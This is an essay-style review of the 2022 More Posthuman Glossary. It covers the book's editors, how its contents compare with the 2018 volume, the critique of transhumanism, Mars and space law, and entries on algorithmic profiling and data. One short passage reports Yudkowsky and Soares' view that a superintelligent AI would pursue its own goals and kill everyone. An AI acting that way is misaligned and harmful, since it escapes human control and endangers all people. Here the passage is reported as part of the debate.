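# More Posthuman Glossary (2022), edited by Rosi Braidotti, Emily Jones and Goda Klumbyte

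## The book, its editors and its relation to the 2018 Posthuman Glossary

*More Posthuman Glossary* (2022) is a collection of 69 short essays on terms in posthuman theory, a field of the humanities whose scholars question how Western thought has defined the human being and whom or what that definition excludes. Rosi Braidotti, Emily Jones and Goda Klumbyte edited the book. Bloomsbury published it on 1 December 2022 as a follow-up to *Posthuman Glossary*, which Braidotti and Maria Hlavajova edited in 2018. Masaryk University's library catalogue gives the imprint year as 2023. The entries run alphabetically from "Acting as Country" to "Weird". Each carries its author's name, and most are two or three pages long. Donna Haraway, the feminist theorist of science, wrote the preface, and the editors wrote an introduction. The entries share a single bibliography of about 35 pages.

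Stefan Herbrechter, who wrote the entry "Critical Posthumanism" for the first volume, distinguishes two readings of "posthumanism" in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* (2026). The word can mean discussion of "the posthuman", a being that comes after the human, or, with the stress on the prefix, discussion of what comes after humanism. Both glossaries lean towards the second reading, which is why they contain a good deal about law, soil and colonial history.

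### The basic terms

Humanism, in this literature, is the view that puts a universal, rational human being at the centre of ethics, politics and knowledge. Its critics argue that this supposedly universal figure has always been a particular kind of person. For example, revolutionary France proclaimed the rights of man in 1789, but French women did not gain the right to vote until 1944.

Anthropocentrism ranks human beings and their interests above all other beings and the environment. A government that measures a river's pollution only by how much it harms the people who fish and drink there is anthropocentric, even if it treats all those people fairly. A person can therefore criticize humanism without criticizing anthropocentrism, or the reverse. Braidotti makes the same distinction in an essay on the "posthuman turn" in philosophy, where anti-humanism criticizes the ideal of "Man" as the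 representative of humanity and anti-anthropocentrism criticizes the hierarchy of species. The two criticisms may overlap, but they come from different traditions.

Posthuman convergence is Braidotti's name for the meeting of two critiques, one of humanism and one of anthropocentrism. If a state licenses a mine on Indigenous land without asking the people who live there, a critic of humanism would notice that those people's views count for less than other people's, while a critic of anthropocentrism would notice that the river and hillside count for nothing. The idea is that both problems have to be examined together. In *Transversal Posthumanities* (2019), Braidotti places new fields such as the environmental, medical and digital humanities within this convergence. The three editors gave the idea its own entry, "Convergences". Braidotti and Jones (2022) also draw on it in another entry,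 *Critical Posthuman Theory*, where they define this strand of posthumanism as work that tries to dismantle hierarchies between humans, such as gender, race and class, along with the supremacy of humans over everything else.

New materialism is a family of theories that treat matter as active, whereas older ways of thinking treat it as passive material for humans to shape. In *Recent Approaches in the Posthuman Turn*, a review of three books on posthumanism, Başak Ağın Dönmez credits new materialism mainly with extending the idea of agency to the nonhuman. "Agency" here means making a difference to what happens, and it doesn't require intention. For example, when a farmer sprays a pesticide on one field and it seeps into the groundwater, it alters the bodies of fish and people downstream in ways nobody intended. A new materialist counts the pesticide among the things that acted.

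### The editors and their fields

Braidotti is a philosopher, now emerita at Utrecht University, whose book *The Posthuman* (2013) did much to establish the field. Jones is a scholar of international law who taught at the University of Essex when the glossary came out and has since moved to Newcastle. Klumbyte works at the University of Kassel in Germany. Her research combines feminist new materialism with the design of algorithmic systems, according to the biographical note in *Posthuman Convergences*, a later collection by the same three editors.

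The table of contents reflects their fields. Of the 168 headwords in the first volume, only Patrick Hanafin's "Posthuman Rights, A Micropolitics of" contains the word "law" or "rights". Four of the 69 in the second volume do ("EcoLaw", "Posthuman International Law and Outer Space", "Post-humanitarian Law" and "Rights of Nature"), and Jones wrote or co-wrote two of them. Gina Heathcote, who co-wrote *The Law of War and Peace* with Jones, contributed "Feminism and Oceans". Klumbyte co-wrote "Algorithmic Governmentality" with Antoinette Rouvroy and "New Materialist Informatics" with Claude Draude, and at least five other headwords concern data or computing. These topics are less new, since the 2018 volume already had entries on AI and algorithms. Braidotti wrote or co-wrote five entries, more than anyone else.

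The editors wrote or co-wrote eight of the 69 entries. Simone Bignall, who edited *Posthuman Ecologies* (2018) with Braidotti, wrote four on her own.

The change of co-editors also matters. Hlavajova, who co-edited the first volume, directs BAK, an art institute in Utrecht, and that volume reflected the connection by including film stills, an annotated video script and several "visual essays". Jones, a lawyer, and Klumbyte, a technology researcher, replaced her for the second.

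### The two volumes side by side

The second volume supplements the first and could not replace it. No headword appears in both books in the same form, and "Anthropocene", "Necropolitics", "Algorithm" and plain "Posthumanism" have no successor in 2022, so readers still need the first volume for those terms. One entry, Stacy Alaimo's "Transcorporeality II: COVID-19 and Climate Change", is an explicit sequel to her 2018 entry "Trans-corporeality", on the movement of substances between bodies and their surroundings. Other links are looser. Braidotti wrote "Posthuman Critical Theory" for the first volume and "Critical Posthuman Theory", with Jones, for the second. Tom Giesbers wrote on "Plasticity" in 2018, and Zakiyyah Iman Jackson on "Ontologized Plasticity" in 2022. Nina Lykke's "Vibrant Death" echoes Jane Bennett's earlier "Vibrant Matter". These pairs suggest that contributors were adapting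 an existing vocabulary, though a shared word does not prove a shared argument.

The 2022 entries have 65 named authors, counting collaborators introduced by "with" and both members of the duo MELT. Eleven of them also wrote entries in 2018: Alaimo, Cecilia Åsberg, Braidotti, Rick Dolphijn, Francesca Ferrando, Matthew Fuller, Jennifer Gabrys, Eben Kirksey, Klumbyte, Lykke and Astrida Neimanis. These eleven wrote or co-wrote 22 of the 69 entries, about a third. Haraway, who had an entry in 2018, returns with the preface. The other 54 authors did not write entries in 2018, which supports at least the word "new" in the publisher's promise of "new and emerging voices".

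Bloomsbury also says that the volume focuses particularly on race, indigeneity and new ideas in radical ecology. Comparing the two books' contents lists is a rough way to test this claim, provided the same rule is applied to both.

Judged by headword alone, five entries in the 2022 book are about race, colonialism or an Indigenous concept: "Acting as Country" ("Country" is the Aboriginal Australian word for the land to which a people belongs), "Ex-colonialism", "Postcolonial and Decolonial Computing", "Postcolonial Drone Scholarship" and "Racializing Assemblages". The 2018 book has three: "Afrofuturism", "Decolonial Critique" and "Neocolonial".

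A wider rule also includes entries about racial or colonial power, Indigenous sovereignty, the Roma, or the detention and exclusion of migrants, whatever their titles. From the 2022 book, this adds "Geontopower", "Ontologized Plasticity", "Relational Sovereignty" and the two entries on Australia's offshore detention of refugees on Manus Island and Nauru. From the 2018 glossary, it adds "Camp", "Nomadic Sensibility", "Necropolitics", "Lampedusa" and "(Un)Documented Citizenship".

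An entry counts under ecology if its headword names the natural environment, or a part or age of it, such as soil, oceans, forests, climate, oil or the Anthropocene (the proposed geological age of human influence). Headwords about animals don't count under ecology in either glossary, nor do borderline cases such as "Fermentation" and "Geomythologies". "Acting as Country" counts only under indigeneity.

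| | 2018 volume | 2022 volume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entries | 168 | 69 |
| Average length of an entry | about 2.7 pages | a little over 2 pages |
| Race, colonialism, indigeneity (narrow rule) | 3 (2%) | 5 (7%) |
| Race, colonialism, indigeneity (wider rule) | 8 (5%) | 10 (14%) |
| Ecology | 27 (16%) | 13 (19%) |

The counts support the claim about race and indigeneity. The share of entries roughly quadruples under the narrow rule and triples under the wider one, although the numbers are small and a single entry changes the 2022 share by over a percentage point. The wider rule also requires judgement. It would be reasonable to add "Animacies", "Expulsions", "Gulf Labor" and "Vertigo Sea" to the 2018 column, which would raise it to 12 entries, or 7 per cent, but that is still only half the 2022 share.

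Ecology's share, by contrast, hardly changes, because the first volume already had so much of it. The kind of ecology may have changed. Many of the 2018 headwords name an epoch or an academic field ("Anthropocene", "(Material) Ecocriticism", "Green/Environmental Humanities"), while the 2022 headwords more often concern farming, compost, humus, oil and the legal standing of nature. The titles give some support to the publisher's phrase if "new ideas" is the part that matters.

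### What a glossary of essays can do

Most of the terms in these books have no settled meaning for a dictionary to record, and several are only a few years old. The glossary form allows entries that differ from dictionary definitions, which are usually anonymous. Sandra Ponzanesi's entry ["Neocolonial"] in the first volume is a fair example.

Ponzanesi begins with a dictionary-style definition of the neocolonial as conditions that revive or re-enact colonial relations. She then contrasts the term with "postcolonial" and discusses cases including foreign investment, humanitarian aid, Chinese lending in Africa, border databases and electronic waste. At the end, she concedes that the term can become too flexible, but defends it. The entry also lists four related entries, including "Anthropocene", "Obsolete Technologies" and "Planetary". It is under three pages long, which leaves little room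 for evidence. For example, Ponzanesi states that Chinese enterprises, and not local African economies, gain from the trade between them, and supports this with a single reference. A monograph would need to give figures and answer economists who disagree.

Reviewing the first volume in the *LSE Review of Books*, Jodie Matthews, a literary scholar at the University of Huddersfield, praised the entries for opening terms up rather than defining them rigidly. Matthews also valued the cross-references, such as those in Serpil Oppermann's "Ecomaterialism", which point to six other entries and so serve as an index to the topic. In *Foucault Studies*, Staunæs and Thomsen (2019) noted that the format leaves no room for longer arguments, but thought the loss worthwhile because the format captures an elusive concept in finer detail. They liked that the book included rival accounts of posthumanism and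 published doctoral candidates alongside Haraway. Among the candidates they named was Klumbyte, who later co-edited the sequel.

Staunæs and Thomsen's main complaint was that a "conceptual explosion" might blur any picture of what a posthuman life would look like. They found the book weak on actual art, since the entry "Art in the Anthropocene" mentions only one concrete work, a Monet. They also noted that the editors cite their opponents properly but invite few of them to contribute. They disclosed that they were close to the field themselves. Both belonged to a project at Aarhus that Braidotti had listed among the field's allied institutions.

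Clemens (2021), in *Comparative Critical Studies*, saw a more basic difficulty in using a glossary, which orders knowledge alphabetically and is about as humanist a form as a book can take, to present a theory critical of such order. Clemens counted this tension among the book's strengths, but thought its experimental entries might make it awkward to use as an undergraduate textbook. By Clemens's count, almost a quarter of the 143 contributors worked outside academic institutions. But the editors were Europeans in European institutions, and contributors from non-Western institutions were still a minority, which Clemens saw as a fault of the field as a whole.

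The second volume addresses some of these criticisms. Its entries are shorter on average than those of 2018, so the objection about argument stands, and its 69 further headwords will not reassure readers worried about a surplus of concepts. On art, it includes "Art and Bioethics", "Posthuman Feminist Aesthetics" and "The Meltionary", an experimental directory of materials and ways of melting, but art no longer has its own editor. The volume responds most substantially to Clemens's complaint. Behrouz Boochani and Elahe Zivardar, who both lived through Australia's offshore detention, are among the contributors, and a larger share of the entries concerns colonialism and indigeneity. The editors, however, were still working at Utrecht, Essex and Kassel.

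The 2022 volume includes "Linguistic Incompossibility" by a Ruth Clemens, who is very likely the reviewer of the same name. The reviewer signed from Utrecht, Braidotti's university, and showed a similar interest in language by proposing "Get A Language!" as a motto for the field at the end of the review.

Some endorsers of each volume contributed to the other. Christine Daigle endorsed *Posthuman Glossary* and then wrote "Transjectivity" for the sequel. The publisher prints two endorsements for *More Posthuman Glossary*, from Felicity Colman and Andrej Radman, who both contributed in 2018. Colman commends its "framework concepts", and Radman welcomes a book that consolidates "just a little more" with every entry. Because these recommendations come from colleagues, they are weak evidence of how the book fares with readers outside the circle. Academic commentators have also been friendly to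 the second volume, praising its range across disciplines and its record of a growing vocabulary, but they have argued little with particular entries.

The same editors later published *Posthuman Convergences* (2025) with Edinburgh University Press, which moves from defining terms to showing methods in use in fields such as marine biology, computer science, law and nursing. The research project AI Forensics announced that Klumbyte and Draude return to new materialist informatics in the book. Kay Sidebottom, who wrote "Cosmic Artisan" for the glossary, and Shukie contribute a chapter on teaching.

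## Critical posthuman theory and its case against transhumanism

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human physical and mental limits. Its supporters hope for drugs that stop ageing, implants that sharpen memory and, in some cases, computers that could run a copy of a person's mind. Critical posthuman theory also concerns what comes after the human, but Braidotti and Jones oppose transhumanism in their entry on the theory. They argue that transhumanism carries the old humanist ideal into the future and would make people less equal.

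### Three strands of posthuman thought

Braidotti and Jones sort posthuman thought into three strands, using a scheme from Braidotti's earlier work.

The reactive strand comes from moral philosophy and defends humanism against its critics. The example is Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher known for the "capabilities approach", which judges a society by what each person is actually able to do, such as eat well, get an education or take part in politics. Braidotti and Jones call this strand "neo-humanism", which makes it an odd kind of posthumanism, so the scheme works better as a list of responses to the problems of humanism.

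The analytic strand comes from science and technology studies, which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. Braidotti and Jones think its members follow new technology closely but often keep universal humanist values without asking what is wrong with them. They say transhumanism "perhaps best exemplifies" this. Placing transhumanism in this strand is debatable, because it is a social movement and many scholars of science and technology dislike it. *Transhumanism* (Farman, 2022), an anthropologist's survey of the movement, cites one such scholar, Andrew Pickering, who objects that transhumanists start from a very narrow idea of what minds and bodies can do.

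The critical strand, which is Braidotti's own, combines the critiques of humanism and anthropocentrism, and starts from the people the humanist ideal left out. If a company developed a prosthetic arm that its user controls by thought, Nussbaum might ask whether everyone who needs the arm can get one. An analytic posthumanist might describe how nerve and machine come to work as one system. A critical posthumanist would also ask whose body the designers took as normal and who mined the metals in it.

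Braidotti and Jones therefore reject Nussbaum's single moral standard for everyone, although they share the aim of equality. They prefer a "situated" ethics, which starts from particular people's circumstances and relationships. They also criticize some of their allies, arguing that new materialists who write about matter alone can lose sight of inequality between humans. Zakiyyah Iman Jackson has warned that calls to move "beyond the human" can reinforce racism.

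### The argument and its premises

The case against transhumanism takes up about a paragraph of the entry. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The humanist ideal was modelled on a particular kind of man, who was European and supposedly governed by reason.
2. Transhumanists keep this ideal and try to perfect it.
3. Enhancement and superhuman intelligence would divide people into those with the technology and those without.
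4. Transhumanism therefore deepens inequality.

History supports the first premise. Besides the exclusion of women, Farman points to slavery and colonial rule, which Europeans justified with a similarly narrow picture of humanity. But this history doesn't show that a universal standard has to exclude anyone. If men barred women from universities because they supposedly lacked reason, one remedy is to admit them. Campaigners against slavery and for women's votes often appealed to universal rights to end such exclusions.

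Nussbaum further defends universalism in *The Capabilities Approach and Ethical Cosmopolitanism* (2007), which presents the approach as a set of political principles that people of different religions, or none, could all accept for their own reasons. The philosopher John Rawls called this an "overlapping consensus". A Catholic and an atheist might agree that every child should go to school while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Nussbaum also does not want everyone to live the same way. A government should make sure people can eat, but a person with enough food may still choose to fast.

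Braidotti and Jones summarize the approach as giving everyone "equal capabilities and opportunities", which is a little loose. Kao explains in *Feminism Embraces the Sewing Machine* that Nussbaum asks all governments to secure a minimum threshold but leaves room for local differences in how they do it. Kao considers the project workable but sees problems in how Nussbaum justifies it. Braidotti's objection is strongest here, because whoever writes the list of capabilities will bring their own assumptions to it. That is a reason to let more people help write the list, which Nussbaum could accept.

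Some transhumanists say they keep the humanist ideal. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, traces the movement to rational humanism in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Braidotti and Jones use the philosopher Francesca Ferrando's term "ultra-humanism" for the pursuit of a faster, stronger and cleverer version of the humanist ideal.

Farman points out that transhumanists do claim the Enlightenment as their heritage, but many also look forward to machine intelligence that leaves human beings behind, which is not a humanist ambition. They also tend to think that humans have no fixed nature to perfect. The inventor Martine Rothblatt, for example, treats sex as a biological inheritance that people should be free to discard. Farman's own criticism is that transhumanists value only the kind of intelligence that a computer could reproduce. This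 seems more accurate, and it would still apply to a transhumanist who did not care about the Man of Reason.

### Who would get the technology

The conclusion depends most on the prediction of two tiers of humanity, which Braidotti and Jones support with a single citation. The prediction is plausible for some technologies. If a memory implant gave its owner an advantage in the job market, part of its value would come from other people not having one, and rich buyers would have little reason to want it to spread. Smallpox vaccine also once divided people into those who had it and those who didn't, but governments distributed it so widely that the disease disappeared. Whether enhancement deepens inequality depends on its price, who pays and whether one person's gain is another's loss.

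Some transhumanists have the same worry. In a critical commentary, *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, Reynolds (2008) reports that only 46 per cent of respondents to a World Transhumanist Association survey thought humans and posthumans could live together in one society. Reynolds infers that a majority expected serious conflict. That may go too far, since some of the other respondents could have been unsure, but the result doesn't suggest that the movement is confident everyone will benefit.

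Bostrom's answer in "Transhumanist Values" (2003) is that everybody should ideally have the opportunity to become posthuman, and that it would be worse if only a small elite did. The reasons include fairness, solidarity, less inequality and self-interest, since a person who supports access for all is more likely to get it. "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005) repeats the commitment, stating that transhumanists believe enhancement technologies should be "made widely available". Braidotti and Jones cite Bostrom as an example of transhumanism that suits capitalism, but they don't discuss this argument.

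They concede that some transhumanists want technology to be used democratically, to increase social justice and economic access. James Hughes, a sociologist and former head of the same association, is the clearest case. In *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, he describes "technoprogressives" as people who think that a safe and equitable future requires political struggle. This concession considerably weakens the entry's conclusion that transhumanism "actively" strengthens inequality. If some transhumanists are trying to spread the technology, the conclusion does not hold for transhumanism as such.

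The argument still supports a narrower conclusion, that the two tiers may appear if a few companies own the technology and sell it to whoever can afford it, even though most transhumanists would regret that outcome. Bostrom says access ought to be wide, but that principle doesn't provide the money for people's treatment.

### Are transhumanists mostly white men in technology?

Braidotti and Jones add that it is "perhaps no coincidence" that most transhumanists are white, middle-class, high-tech men from the Global North, symbolized by Elon Musk. They cite no demographic figures, though some exist.

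The evidence on sex and race is strong. In *Transhumanists*, Pellissier (2012) reported on a survey of 818 people, 90 per cent of them male and 85 per cent white. Reynolds also puts the association's membership at 90 per cent male. Farman, writing a decade later, still describes the membership as overwhelmingly white, mostly Anglo-American and predominantly male.

The rest of the description is less certain. Only 28 per cent of Pellissier's respondents worked in computing or mathematics, which is far above those fields' share of the general population but not a majority. More than half had a degree, which may suggest they were middle class, but the published summary gives no incomes. Hughes (2007), in *H+ and Religion*, puts 45 per cent of the association's members in the United States and 55 per cent elsewhere, but doesn't say how many of the latter lived in poorer countries. These surveys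 are also old, and respondents chose to take part. Pellissier found many respondents through the social media followings of two well-known futurists.

Even if this description of transhumanists is entirely right, it is unclear what follows from it. Braidotti and Jones suggest that transhumanists overlook inequality because few of them suffer from it. But a very unrepresentative group can still care about inequality, although it may understand the problem badly. Musk is one of the richest people in the world, and his politics are a poor guide to those of other transhumanists. When the IEET surveyed its readers in 2013, the self-described technoprogressives were 91 per cent male and 91 per cent white, and 42 per cent of them also called themselves anti-racist. In Pellissier's survey, 61 per cent of respondents counted ending social inequity among their top ambitions.

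### A danger to rich and poor alike

The argument about two tiers assumes that whoever owns a superhuman intelligence will benefit from it, but some researchers doubt that anyone would. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers using present methods cannot reliably determine what goals a superintelligent AI will have. They expect such a system to pursue its own goals and kill everyone in the process, including the people who paid for it, which would make the poor's lack of access a lesser problem.

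Braidotti and Jones don't address this possibility. They come nearest in the glossary's entry on space law, *Posthuman International Law and Outer Space* (Jones and Braidotti, 2022), which cites the media theorist Joanna Zylinska's view that apocalyptic stories about the environment express "masculinist and Eurocentric panic". A critic could say the same of stories about AI, but engineers would still have to work out whether they can control the system, because people's motives for giving a warning don't determine whether the danger is real.

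Critical posthuman theory does add a complaint about inequality. If a handful of companies in rich countries might kill everyone, billions of people face a danger they had no say in creating and may never have expected to profit from. The complaint holds even if everyone would be harmed equally.

### Braidotti's more recent remarks

Braidotti has since turned the argument into a warning about democracy. The fullest recent version is an undated essay in the Berggruen Institute's *Cosmic Bells*, which shares some wording with *Future Relics*, the American Academy in Rome's announcement of a June 2025 lecture by Braidotti. Braidotti accuses transhumanists of ignoring the social and environmental consequences of enhancement, although the transhumanist case for wide access is an argument about social consequences. Braidotti also names Musk as their most visible political spokesperson and Bostrom,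 who is a philosopher, as one of their "chief scientists".

The essay's argument about power is stronger. Braidotti objects that Big Tech companies promise human liberation while gathering wealth and influence, and uses the economist Yanis Varoufakis's word "technofeudalism" for the result. The host's notes for a podcast interview, Extrapolate with Rob Hof, give a blunter version, in which Braidotti sees transhumanism as an attempt by tech oligarchies to replace democracy with hierarchical societies.

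Braidotti also proposes an alternative, which the 2022 entry lacked, in which communities decide democratically how to live with enhancement and intelligent machines, and some may refuse enhancement altogether. This would protect people from a single model of progress. But Braidotti also predicts that enhancement will create two tiers, and if it does, a community that refuses it will be in the lower one. Local choice would also need international rules behind it, because no community could opt out of a dangerous superintelligence built elsewhere.

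Braidotti discussed technological and climate upheaval in an interview for ABC Radio's *Can ‘planetary civics’ save us from techno-catastrophe?* (February 2026), which presented her view as posthumanist and as neither blindly optimistic nor despairing.

### Mars as a test case

The entry on outer space applies the argument to plans for settling Mars. Posthuman work on international law was still new in 2022. Jones and Arvidsson describe their later collection, *International Law and Posthuman Theory*, as the first book to bring this work together.

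Jones and Braidotti criticize international law for treating everything nonhuman as an object. A government may protect a landscape as a venerable site or mine it as a resource, but either way the landscape matters only for what people want from it. They argue that billionaires' proposals to move selected people to Mars would extend this treatment to another planet, with humans starting on Mars's resources after using up the Earth's. Jones and Braidotti call this an "applied transhumanist project" and note that its supporters speak openly of colonization without seeming troubled by the word's history.

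The comparison with colonialism is only partly convincing. As far as anyone knows, Mars has no inhabitants to dispossess, and dispossession was central to what made European colonialism wrong. The parallel is closer on ownership. A company that transported the first settlers could also own their housing and air, and so have more power over them than most colonial governors had over settlers. The entry also groups Jeff Bezos with Musk, although Bezos has mainly promoted orbital habitats and moving heavy industry off Earth to preserve it.

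In 2018 the legal scholar Keina Yoshida called for a feminist founding constitution for Mars, so that settlers would not repeat existing inequalities. Jones and Braidotti call this "a great idea" but doubt it for two reasons. Its drafters would have to decide who makes decisions and who may own what, which would mean laying down universal rules. More fundamentally, they think that colonizing Mars would be colonial, and therefore anti-feminist, even if feminists led it.

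They prefer what Zylinska calls a "feminist counterapocalypse", which means giving up the story of escape and changing how people live with one another and other species on Earth. This is a coherent reason not to go to Mars, but it is less helpful if other people go anyway. In 2020 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, put a clause in the terms of service for its Starlink internet business stating that no Earth-based government has authority over activities on Mars. Companies may therefore write the rules there if feminists decline to draft a constitution.

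### What space law allows

Jones and Braidotti also overstate existing law when they claim that it makes outer space a global commons, which nobody may exploit commercially. They cite the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Moon Agreement of 1979.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars countries from appropriating any part of space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by occupying it or by any other means. But the treaty contains no general ban on commerce. Article VI requires governments to authorize and supervise private operators, which implies that they are allowed in space, and companies have sold satellite services for decades. Mining is more contentious. Some lawyers think that a company selling ice from the Moon would be appropriating part of it. Others compare the company to a fishing crew, which may own its catch without owning the sea.

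The Moon Agreement, which also covers Mars, is stricter. It makes the resources of these bodies the "common heritage of mankind" and commits its members to set up an international system to manage the exploitation of those resources once that becomes feasible. The system would regulate mining rather than simply forbid it. The agreement has fewer than 20 members. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Saudi Arabia has withdrawn.

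Jones and Braidotti were right to see American policy moving towards private ownership. Since 2015, US law has allowed American companies to own the resources they extract in space. In 2020 the United States launched the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for space exploration. Signatories agree that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. Eight countries signed at first, and more than 50 had signed by the end of 2025, though not Russia or China. The Accords are not legally binding and cannot amend the treaty, but their reading of it becomes harder to challenge when so many governments endorse it.

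The legal error affects what critics of space mining should do. Because the treaty doesn't ban commercial exploitation, they can't stop it by asking governments to enforce the treaty. They need new rules that other countries will accept, and drafting those rules involves the same decisions about ownership and authority that made Jones and Braidotti doubt a constitution for Mars.

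## The entries on algorithms, data and computing

Braidotti and Hlavajova's 2018 glossary has separate entries on AI and the algorithm, as well as "Algorithmic Studies" and "Computational Turn". The 2022 volume has no entry on AI but covers narrower concepts, such as the profile, the proxy and data as a kind of property. These entries are not openly available, but their authors have explained the same ideas in articles and interviews, which are the best guide to the terms.

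### Algorithmic governmentality

"Governmentality" is Michel Foucault's word for how authorities steer people's conduct, including through statistics and advice as well as commands. Algorithmic governmentality is Antoinette Rouvroy's term for governing people through data profiles and predictions instead of openly debated norms. Rouvroy, a legal philosopher at the University of Namur, wrote the entry with Klumbyte.

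Rouvroy and Berns (2013), in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*, divide the process into three stages, which overlap in practice:

1. Organizations collect and store data by default, often before they know what they will use it for. Each record, such as a purchase or a journey, loses its context and seems too trivial for anyone to object to.
2. Software searches the data for correlations without starting from a hypothesis. The results are profiles, or sets of traits that tend to occur together.
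3. An organization matches a person to a profile, predicts what that person will do and acts first. A bank may refuse a loan, or a shop may change what a customer sees on the screen.

In *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016), Rouvroy gives the example of life insurers who could search online forums for signs that a customer is a victim of domestic violence, and then charge more or refuse cover because the customer may die early. That might be actuarially sound, but Rouvroy objects that people ought to share such a risk.

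The insurer in this example uses fragments of data about one person and patterns drawn from thousands of people. It bypasses the person, in Rouvroy's sense, because it never has to speak to the customer or ask them to explain anything.

Public norms disappear in a similar way. Rouvroy (2013), in *The end(s) of critique*, contrasts profiles with laws, which are debated openly and enforced imperfectly. A driver who breaks a speed limit can argue in court that the limit is too low. If software caps the car's speed, the driver can't commit the offence, so there is no court case in which to challenge the limit.

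Profiling involves norms in one sense, because somebody decides what to predict and which mistakes to tolerate. Rouvroy and Berns accept that people design these systems for their own purposes. By "a-normative" they mean only that the software compares each case with a shifting set of correlations instead of a general standard such as the average man. Rouvroy also calls profiles norms, though implicit ones. In a 2022 interview with Athanasiadou and Klumbyte, Rouvroy says that the "objective function", the quantity a system is built to maximize, reflects the interests the system serves.

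Giving these answers means accepting most of the objection. The remaining complaint is about accountability, since companies set norms that outsiders can't see or contest. This is a better argument than the claim that there are no norms, and legislators can act on it. American lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and European law restricts significant decisions made by software alone.

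Rouvroy also sets aside whether the predictions are accurate, calling this "not really crucial" to her argument, but accuracy matters to someone whose insurer has wrongly classed them as likely to die. Rouvroy and Berns say that false positives never count as failures in fraud or terrorism prevention, because the aim is to miss no real case. That may be true of some airport security, but a lender loses money whenever it turns away a good customer, so it has a reason to count its mistakes.

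The philosopher Bernard Stiegler, replying to Rouvroy, thought systems of this kind would destroy themselves. He cited Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, who admitted after the 2008 crash that financial models had relied on only about twenty years of data. Rather than ban the technology, Stiegler wanted people to use the time that automation saves to think and interpret together, which would require redistributing that time.

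### Pattern discrimination and proxy reasoning

The title of Clemens Apprich's entry, "Pattern Discrimination", has two meanings. In engineering, discrimination means telling one class of thing from another, such as a voice from background noise. In ordinary speech, it means treating a group unfairly. The title draws attention to how the first kind of discrimination can lead to the second.

Olga Goriunova's entry is about proxy reasoning. A proxy is a measurable feature that stands in for another that is not measured or not allowed to be used, and proxy reasoning is inference from the proxy to that other feature. It can be harmless, as when a doctor takes a temperature to check for an infection. Pattern discrimination concerns how a system sorts people and what happens to them as a result, and proxy reasoning is the inference behind that sorting.

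An invented example shows how they connect. A lender receives 2,000 applications, half from racial group A and half from racial group B. Half the applicants live in the North postcode and half in the South. In North, 90 per cent of applicants have steady jobs, whatever their race. In South, 50 per cent do. People with steady jobs default on 4 per cent of loans and everyone else on 16 per cent.

The lender removes race from its model but keeps postcode, and it doesn't ask about jobs. The model predicts that 5.2 per cent of borrowers in North will default and 10 per cent in South. The lender approves anyone whose predicted rate is below 8 per cent, which means everyone in North and no one in South.

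| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Living in North | 800 | 200 |
| With a steady job | 820 | 580 |
| Approved using postcode | 800 | 200 |
| Approved using jobs instead | 820 | 580 |

Removing race did not change the model's decisions, because within each postcode the two groups repay equally well. Postcode is a proxy for job security, which the lender wants to know about, and also for race, which it is not allowed to use.

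Asking about jobs would help the lender, which would make 1,400 loans instead of 1,000 and expect 56 defaults instead of 52. The 500 people in South with steady jobs would get loans, while the 100 people in North without steady jobs would lose theirs. The gap between the groups would shrink from 60 percentage points to 24. Whether the remaining gap is unfair depends on why fewer people in group B have steady jobs, which the lender can't tell from its data.

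Even a steady job is only a proxy for repayment. Every prediction uses some present feature to stand in for the future, so a critic can't reasonably object to proxies as such. It is more useful to ask which proxies a lender may use and who checks the results. Checking also requires a record of applicants' race, because nobody could calculate the gap between racial groups without one.

*The Digital Subject* (Goriunova 2019) studies how organizations build "digital subjects" by matching, correlating and modelling data. In one example, a person in South with a steady job has a 4 per cent risk of default, but the lender deals with a digital subject whose risk is 10 per cent.

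Pondering AI's *AI Abstractions with Olga Goriunova*, an interview about her book *Ideal Subjects*, discusses how predictions create future realities. The lender could do this without noticing, because it never lends in South and so has no repayment records from there that could reveal its mistake. Some businesses in South may close for lack of credit, which would make steady jobs rarer and seem to confirm the model.

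### Posthuman data and property

Jannice Käll, a legal scholar, wrote the entry "Posthuman Data". In *The Materiality of Data as Property* (2020), she asks how data became something a company could own. She compares data to oil, which had to be extracted before anyone could sell it.

Käll's account starts with "dematerialization", in which people learn to think of data as separate from the bodies it describes and from the minerals, servers and labour needed to produce it. Talk of "the cloud" encourages this by hiding the buildings full of machines that need cooling. Lawyers then turn the separated data into a commodity, partly through intellectual property, which already covers computer code and some genetic information, and partly through standard contracts that make users agree to data collection before they can use a service.

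Unlike most property, data can also be used by its owner to influence the person it describes. A company can use a record of someone's behaviour to influence what that person does next, then record the result and start again. Käll calls this "affective control".

Western law generally divides the world into persons and the things they own. A data profile blurs this line because it is a thing in a company's accounts, but it came from a person and the company uses it to steer that person. Käll therefore doubts that privacy rights go far enough, since they defend the line between person and thing when companies already trade in data that crosses it. She also notes that something separated from a person need not become property. Human organs, for example, are not necessarily traded.

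Käll may underestimate existing law. She says privacy rights limit certain uses of data but not the trade in it. But European companies need a legal basis to sell personal data, as they do for any other use. She also says that data has no set way of leaving ownership comparable to the expiry of copyright. The EU's special right for database makers does expire after 15 years, though substantial new investment can restart the period.

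Her argument is stronger for data that no longer identifies anyone. Rouvroy told Athanasiadou and colleagues that a profile "is not really anyone". No individual can therefore refuse consent to it, yet it still affects what people are offered. Rouvroy proposes that consent to data processing should be a collective right as well as an individual one. That fits the problem better, but somebody would have to decide which collective votes and what happens to the minority.

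Käll finds some hope in the blurring of persons and things, because it may help people connect with those whom earlier law treated as less than human. But this history could equally support a firmer boundary, since laws harmed enslaved people by classing them as things, and many of them fought to be recognized as persons.

### New materialist informatics

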